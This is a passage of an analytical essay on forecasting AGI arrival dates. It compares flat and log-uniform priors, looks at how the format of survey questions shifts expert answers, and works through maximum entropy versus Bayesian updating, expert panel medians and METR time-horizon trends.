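The 29 one-year bins don't distort the forecast here because the person's considered view was already flat. If it had been log-uniform, the same bins would have lowered the stated chance from 47% to 37%. A forecaster who finds a list of equal-length bins about equally likely therefore has only weak evidence for a flat prior, since the list may have produced part of that impression. Bins that double in length would pull the same person towards a log-uniform prior.

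The repartitioning argument against maximum entropy concerns an ideal reasoner. The pull toward an even split is a different problem, a bias that an analyst can partly correct. In the model, someone asked separately for the chance of arrival by year 5 and by year 10 answers 24.7% and 36.7%. Each question has two possible answers, so the even split contributes 15 percentage points to each estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other removes it. The difference of 12.1 points is still smaller than the 17.2 points the person's knowledge supports, but every other interval inside the range shrinks in the same proportion. The intervals keep their relative sizes, and an analyst who can estimate the weight on the even split can recover their full sizes.

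Changing the units of the answer may matter more than changing the bins. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, the institute found in 2023 that people's estimates of the risk of human extinction differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on whether they were asked for a percentage or for "1 in X". A percentage scale makes 1% look like a small answer, while "1 in X" has no obvious smallest answer, much as a log-uniform prior has no obvious shortest wait.

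### Asking for a year or for a probability

Surveys of AI researchers provide a direct test of whether the format matters for dates. The October 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* had 2,778 participants, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. The organisers assigned each person at random to one of two formats:

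- In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents said how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely.
- In the fixed-years format, respondents gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

Both formats ask for three points on the same curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey in the series, calls them logically equivalent apart from sampling different points, but found that they led to different answers on every forecasting question. The 2022 and 2023 surveys found the same, and the fixed-years format produced later forecasts each time.

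For machines that outperform people at every task, the median answers in 2023 were as follows, according to Adamczewski.

| Probability in the question | Median answer | Number of years in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The chance of arrival within 20 years was 50% in one format and 30% in the other. After Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years in the fixed-years format. The difference also appears for nearer, more concrete milestones. For automating the work of a retail salesperson, the median answer in the fixed-years format was a 50% chance by 2043, but in the fixed-probabilities format 85% of respondents put the 50% point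 in 2043 or earlier.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that paid online workers showed the same pattern in 2016, so it isn't unique to AI experts. Nobody has established which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. The series' newest published results on the two formats are from 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* described the results in October 2025 as "coming soon".

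The bias towards an even split can't fully explain the gap. Each fixed-years question has two possible answers, so the bias should push responses towards 50%. That fits the low figure for 40 years, but it would also have raised the figure for 10 years, where the median was only 10%. Respondents in the other format reached 10% after 5 years. The choice of years might also contribute, and it varies between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, asked about 1, 5 and 10 years.

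The gap matters for anyone who starts from a pair of bounds, because the bounds can depend on how the question is asked. When researchers were asked how many years it would take for them to be 90% sure of arrival, the typical answer was 50, which makes 50 look like a reasonable upper bound. But when they were asked for the probability of arrival within 40 years, the typical answer was only 50%. A forecaster who says "between 1 and 30 years" has answered a question about years, and might not give a probability near zero if asked how likely a wait of more than 30 years is.

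A change of wording had a still larger effect. The survey asked some people when machines would outperform humans at all tasks and others when they would do so in all occupations. The two milestones seem nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Before answering, the second group had considered four particular occupations and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made a long delay easier to imagine, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause.

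The two formats also differ for respondents who doubt that AI will ever automate every occupation. These respondents can answer the fixed-years questions with low probabilities, but the fixed-probabilities questions require a year by which the chance reaches 90%, and some people seem to have responded with enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

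Fitting a curve can then remove much of the doubt that a respondent expressed. The organisers used gamma distributions, which have no upper bound but assign no probability to "never". A gamma curve also can't match every set of three points. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but whose fitted curve put it at 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. Curves that matched all three points barely changed the combined forecast, so the poor fit mainly matters to anyone who wants to know what an individual believes.

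### Question ranges on forecasting platforms

On a forecasting platform, the person who writes a question about a date usually sets its range, and participants spread their probability over it. Each bound can be open or closed, and a closed bound rules out anything beyond it. In *numerical question updates*, an older note on the site's tools, Metaculus expected open upper bounds to be common.

With an open bound, Metaculus records only the total probability beyond it and scores an outcome there like the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the range ends at year 30, waits of 31 years and 300 years earn the same score, and so does "never" if the question resolves as beyond the range. Participants therefore don't have to describe a tail they may know nothing about. But in the version the older note describes, they couldn't set the probability beyond the bound directly. It came from the tail of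 the bell-shaped curve they had chosen, so moving the curve to change the forecast for the next decade also changed the chance of "later or never".

The range also has a scale, which can be linear or logarithmic. A guide to Metaculus's programming interface on skills.sh lists a minimum, a maximum and, for logarithmic questions, a "zero point" among the settings, and says that a continuous question normally has 200 steps within its range. On a linear scale from 1 to 30 years, each step covers 53 days. On a logarithmic scale over the same range, with its zero point at today's date, the first step covers about six days and the last about six months. A participant who spreads probability evenly over the 200 steps therefore gets a flat prior on the linear scale and a log-uniform prior on the logarithmic scale.

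## How a flat prior responds to passing years and other evidence

The upper bound also determines how a flat forecast changes over time. Each year that passes without the AI arriving is ruled out, and Bayes's rule redistributes its probability among the remaining years in proportion to what they already had. A flat prior therefore stays flat over a shorter interval, and its density rises every year.

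### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, or the chance of arrival per year given no arrival before, is the density divided by the probability that remains. For a flat prior between a and b, the density is 1/(b − a) and the probability remaining at year t is (b − t)/(b − a), so

hazard rate at year t = 1/(b − t).

The flat prior's hazard rate depends on the distance to the upper bound but not on the lower bound. The log-uniform prior has a hazard rate of 1/[t ln(b/t)], which falls at first and then rises. The table compares both priors with a constant hazard of 4.7% a year from year 1, which gives the same median wait as the flat prior but leaves a 25% chance of waiting more than 30 years.

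| Years passed without arrival | Flat: chance in the next year | Log-uniform: chance in the next year | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 20% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 11 | 5.3% | 9% | 4.7% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 9% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 20% | 22% | 4.7% |
| 29 | 100% | 100% | 4.7% |

The three forecasters also revise their median dates differently. With a flat prior, each year without arrival moves the median six months later, so the remaining wait shrinks. With a constant hazard, the median moves a full year later each year, so the remaining wait never changes. The log-uniform forecaster's median moves most in the early years. Going from year 1 to year 2 without arrival moves it from year 5.5 to year 7.7.

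### Whether AI research resembles a countdown

A flat prior suits the wait for a bus because the timetable guarantees that the bus will come within 30 minutes. With AI, the yearly chance of crossing a threshold should depend on what researchers do. Growing budgets and better methods are good reasons for it to rise, but the flat prior's hazard rises only because fewer years remain in the interval. It would climb from 3.4% to 6.7% in the first fourteen years whether investment grew tenfold or stopped, and it would increase fivefold between years 25 and 29.

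Long failure can also lower the hazard. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that current methods are nearly good enough, with a 20% chance of success each year, or that they lack something basic, with a 1% chance. The overall chance of success in the first year is 10.5%. After ten years of failure, the second view is much more likely than the first, and the chance for the next year is only 3.0%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a falling hazard for the same reason.

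For a technology that many people are pursuing, the most plausible pattern is probably a hazard that rises for a while, as effort grows and the remaining problems shrink, and eventually falls if success still doesn't come. A flat prior can roughly match the initial rise, but its final climb to certainty is hard to defend without an actual deadline. If a forecaster reaches year 29 and isn't certain the technology will arrive within twelve months, they didn't believe the upper bound in the first place.

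After one year has passed, moving that bound from 30 years to 40 lowers the chance for the next year from 3.4% to 2.6%. After 25 years, the same change lowers it from 20% to 6.7%. Allowing for uncertainty about the bound removes most of the rise in the yearly chance. If the bound is log-uniform between 10 and 100 years, as in the earlier worked case, the chance for the next year stays between about 4% and 6% for the first fifty years.

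### Evidence that rules out dates

Reassuringly, two ways of updating the flat prior agree when years pass without arrival. At year 5, a forecaster could condition the old prior on the lack of arrival, or discard that prior and maximise entropy again between years 5 and 30. Both methods assign 4% to each remaining year. Teddy Seidenfeld, a critic of maximum entropy, showed in 1986 that the two agree whenever the new information only excludes possibilities.

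The proof takes one line. Let p be the prior, A the set of waits that are still possible, and q any distribution confined to A. Then

D(q, p) = D(q, p conditioned on A) − ln p(A).

The last term is the same for every q, and the first term reaches its minimum of zero when q is the conditioned prior. Bayes's rule therefore gives the distribution closest to the old prior. When p is flat, this distribution also has the highest entropy on A.

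The result holds for any prior p, so it gives no reason to prefer a flat one. A log-uniform forecaster who keeps the original zero point gets the same agreement. The two log-uniform forecasters discussed earlier disagreed because the second one restarted the scale at year 5, which changed the base measure.

### Evidence about an average

This agreement does not hold for other kinds of information. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found that Bayes's rule and maximum entropy conflict when the reasoner learns an average. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, explains the conflict with a die. Each face starts with probability 1/6, and the reasoner then learns the die's expected value. Maximizing entropy makes each face *r* times as likely as the face numbered one lower, for some constant *r*.

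Whatever a is, the probability of a 1 or a 6 exceeds that of a 3 or a 4 by an amount proportional to

a(1 − a²)(1 − a³),

which is positive unless a equals 1. A 2 or a 5 is also likelier than a 3 or a 4. The two middle faces start with a combined probability of 33.3%, and any average other than 3.5 lowers it. An average of 4.5 brings it down to 28.0%, and an average of 5 to 20.8%. Averages of 2.5 and 2 have the same effects.

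Under the rules of probability, the probability a person assigns now must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to assign after learning something. If every possible report except one would lower the probability of the middle faces, and none would raise it, the reasoner must already be certain of hearing that one report. Starting with 1/6 for each face is therefore consistent with using maximum entropy later only if the reasoner is sure in advance that the average will be 3.5.

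A forecaster with a flat prior from 1 to 30 years has the same problem. Suppose a trusted source is about to announce the expected wait. If the answer is either 8.5 or 22.5 years, updating by maximum entropy lowers the probability of the middle third of the interval from 33% to 22%. The forecaster knows before the announcement that any answer except 15.5 years will lower this probability, so either 33% was too high or the planned method of updating is wrong.

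Defenders have given several replies. Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, held that the result shows consistency with Bayes's rule. They pointed out that learning that the average equals the middle value gives the same probabilities as having no reason to favour any case, and they took the two statements to mean the same thing. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that only the first statement contains positive information about the average. This seems right, because someone who has measured a die's average at 3.5 knows more than someone who has never seen it thrown.

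The philosopher Brian Skyrms offered a more constructive reply in 1985, which Yu defends. An average isn't an event on a single throw, so Bayes's rule needs a larger set of possibilities. Skyrms used very long sequences of throws and gave every sequence the same probability. Conditioning on the sequences that average 5 then gives a six a probability of 48%, as maximum entropy does. Nearly all the sequences average about 3.5, which explains the certainty that Friedman and Shimony found. Yu argues that this certainty is harmless, because probability one in an infinite space doesn't make other averages impossible, and the reasoner can still learn that the average is 5. Any other way of enlarging the set would also impose some prior on future evidence.

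Yu is right that every such method makes assumptions, but some are much worse than others. A forecaster who gives probability one to hearing "15.5 years" should be willing to bet heavily against every other answer, and would soon lose money. Friedman also objected to treating the trials as independent when the underlying probabilities are unknown. A long run that strongly favours some results is a reason to expect more of them.

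*Entropic Inference* (2012), which defends the method, treats such trouble as a warning that reasoning from incomplete information is risky. On this view, choosing a constraint is a judgement, and its merit depends on whether the resulting predictions succeed. This is sensible in physics, but someone forecasting a single event gets very little such feedback.

### What a panel of forecasters adds

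The theorem gives a flat prior for someone who knows nothing but the bounds, so its relevance depends on whether anybody knows that little. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median arrival year, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, was 2047.

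A flat prior from the date of the survey to 2100 has a median of about 2063. It gives a 32% chance of arrival by 2050, while the experts gave 50%.

A forecaster who trusts the panel can add its median as a constraint. If half of the probability must fall before 2050 and half after it, the total entropy is

ln 2 + ½ × (entropy within the first period) + ½ × (entropy within the second period).

Entropy is highest when the density is flat within each period. The first period lasts almost 24 years, so it gets about 2.1% a year, and the second lasts 50 years, so it gets 1%. The next table also shows what happens when the forecaster adds the 25% and 75% points.

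| Period | Flat to 2100 | With the panel's median | With its 25%, 50% and 75% points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2039 | 1.4% a year | 2.1% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 2039 to 2050 | 1.4% a year | 2.1% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 2050 to 2065 | 1.4% a year | 1.0% a year | 1.7% a year |
| 2065 to 2100 | 1.4% a year | 1.0% a year | 0.7% a year |

With only the median, the density drops by half at the start of 2050, which probably no panellist intended. With all three points, the density is fairly level for four decades and then much lower. The experts' forecast is therefore flatter than one might expect, but over a range that effectively ends around 2065.

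The additional points also make the choice of base measure matter less. If the shortest possible wait is one year, flat and log-uniform priors up to 2100 differ by 32 percentage points on the chance of arrival within five years. Adding the panel's median cuts the difference to 17 percentage points, and also adding the 25% point cuts it to 7.

Friedman and Shimony's problem arises again here, because a forecaster with a flat prior could have known beforehand that any reported median other than 2063 would lower the density in 2063. A median of 2050 or 2076 lowers it from 1.4% to 1.0%. The problem disappears if the panel reports the chance of arrival by a fixed date, such as 2050, because answers above and below the flat prior's 32% can balance. Averages as such don't cause the problem, since *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods* (2012) shows that constraints on probabilities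 can themselves take the form of constraints on averages. The problem depends on how the forecaster turns a report into a constraint, which *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* identifies as crucial to the whole dispute about conditionalisation.

### The shape that Ord recommends

The philosopher Toby Ord, in the March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* from Forethought, recommends that everyone adopt a distribution with an early peak and a long right tail. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038, an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival in the next five years. Transformative AI here loosely means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

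These figures imply an average chance of about 3.5% a year for the first three years. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived, the chance is then about 6% a year until 2038, and it averages less than 2% a year from then through the first decades of the next century. The yearly chance rises and then falls, as one would expect for a technology that people are actively trying to build but that might prove very hard to build.

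Ord uses a similar forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, to show what such a distribution means in words. Kokotajlo's forecast peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood the forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord calls this a pretty good summary, though it understates the information in the curve. So a person who says "no idea" may not have even a roughly flat distribution in mind.

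### Forecasts for different thresholds

Other current forecasts are much earlier than the panel's, partly because they concern different things. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that Legg defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. Legg expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In November 2026 Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

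Metaculus has separate questions for a "weakly general" and a "general" AI system, and in a 2026 snapshot their medians were September 2027 and November 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the definition of "general" is both too strict, since it includes robotics, and too lax, since a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
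|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Within two to three years |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Metaculus | A "general" system that passes four tests, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
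| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Definitions explain only part of the spread. Kokotajlo's threshold is at least as demanding as the panel's, yet Kokotajlo's median is twenty years earlier. But knowing which threshold the question concerns still gives a forecaster some information about the date. Legg, for example, gives minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A forecaster who adopted the range of 1 to 30 years for that threshold in early December 2026 would give it about 0.2%, because the lower bound excludes all but the last few weeks of 2027.

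### How far forecasts have moved

In 2020 the average forecast on Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away. Five years later, as Ord recounts, the average was about 5 years. A flat prior with a median wait of 50 years runs from now to 100 years away. After five years without AGI, it runs to 95 years away and its median wait is 47.5 years. Under this prior, the passing of time would account for 2.5 years of the 45-year fall in the Metaculus forecast.

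The rest of the fall has to come from other evidence or from changes in who was forecasting, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the platform attracts people unusually interested in AI. A person who starts with a flat prior can respond to the same evidence, but they must judge how likely that evidence would be under each possible date, and the maximum-entropy theorem doesn't help them do this.

Without such judgements, the median date can only move later. Actual forecasts have moved both ways. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 when about 1,500 people had answered. It was June 2033 in autumn 2025 and back to November 2030 by the later 2026 snapshot. New evidence doesn't always cause a large revision. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, reports only slightly earlier dates after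 improvements to the model and its evidence.

Recent AI progress has mostly been faster than forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one. A flat prior with the same median would have given a solution by then about a 3% chance.

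### How much a trend narrows the gap

Trends in AI performance are the most obvious evidence that a forecaster with "no idea" leaves out. The evaluation group METR tracks AI's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the institute's expert survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a new model at 3.1 hours.

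Suppose that in May 2026 a forecaster wanted to know when this length would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. That would take 9.3 doublings. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the same rates apply at 80% reliability, the wait is between 3.4 and 5.4 years. This example uses 5 years.

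To update on this, the forecaster needs a likelihood, a rule for how probable the trend's answer would be if the true wait were t years. A simple one treats the trend as usually right to within some factor:

L(t) = exp(−[ln(t/5)]² / 2σ²),

where σ is the natural logarithm of the typical error factor. Multiplying each prior by L(t) and rescaling gives the updated forecasts.

| Typical error of the trend | Chance within 5 years, from flat | Chance within 5 years, from log-uniform | Median wait, from flat | Median wait, from log-uniform |
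|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trend evidence | 14% | 47% | 15.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Factor of 4 | 17% | 48% | 12.5 years | 5.2 years |
| Factor of 2 | 25% | 50% | 7.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Factor of 1.5 | 34% | 50% | 5.9 years | 5.0 years |

Updating on a trend that is usually right to within a factor of two narrows the gap between the two medians from ten years to about three. The chances of arrival within five years remain further apart, at 25% on the flat prior and 50% on the log-uniform one. Both exceed the organisation's 20% cut-off, so it would now prepare on either prior. The flat prior's updated curve is the log-uniform prior's updated curve with the time to arrival multiplied by exp(σ²), where σ is the natural log of the trend's typical error factor, except for small effects near the bounds. This multiplier is 1.6 when the typical error is a factor of two, and 1.2 when it is a factor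 of 1.5.

The forecaster still has to judge how reliable the trend is. The three doubling times alone give waits that differ by a factor of 1.6, and past forecasts have missed by more. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 97% on the mathematics test FrontierMath in 2030, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026, in roughly a quarter of that time. If errors that large are typical, a single trend barely reduces the influence of the prior. Four independent trends, each typically off by a factor of four, would together be as informative as one that is typically off by a factor of two. But most AI trends depend on the same chips, researchers and money, so a forecaster can't treat them as independent.
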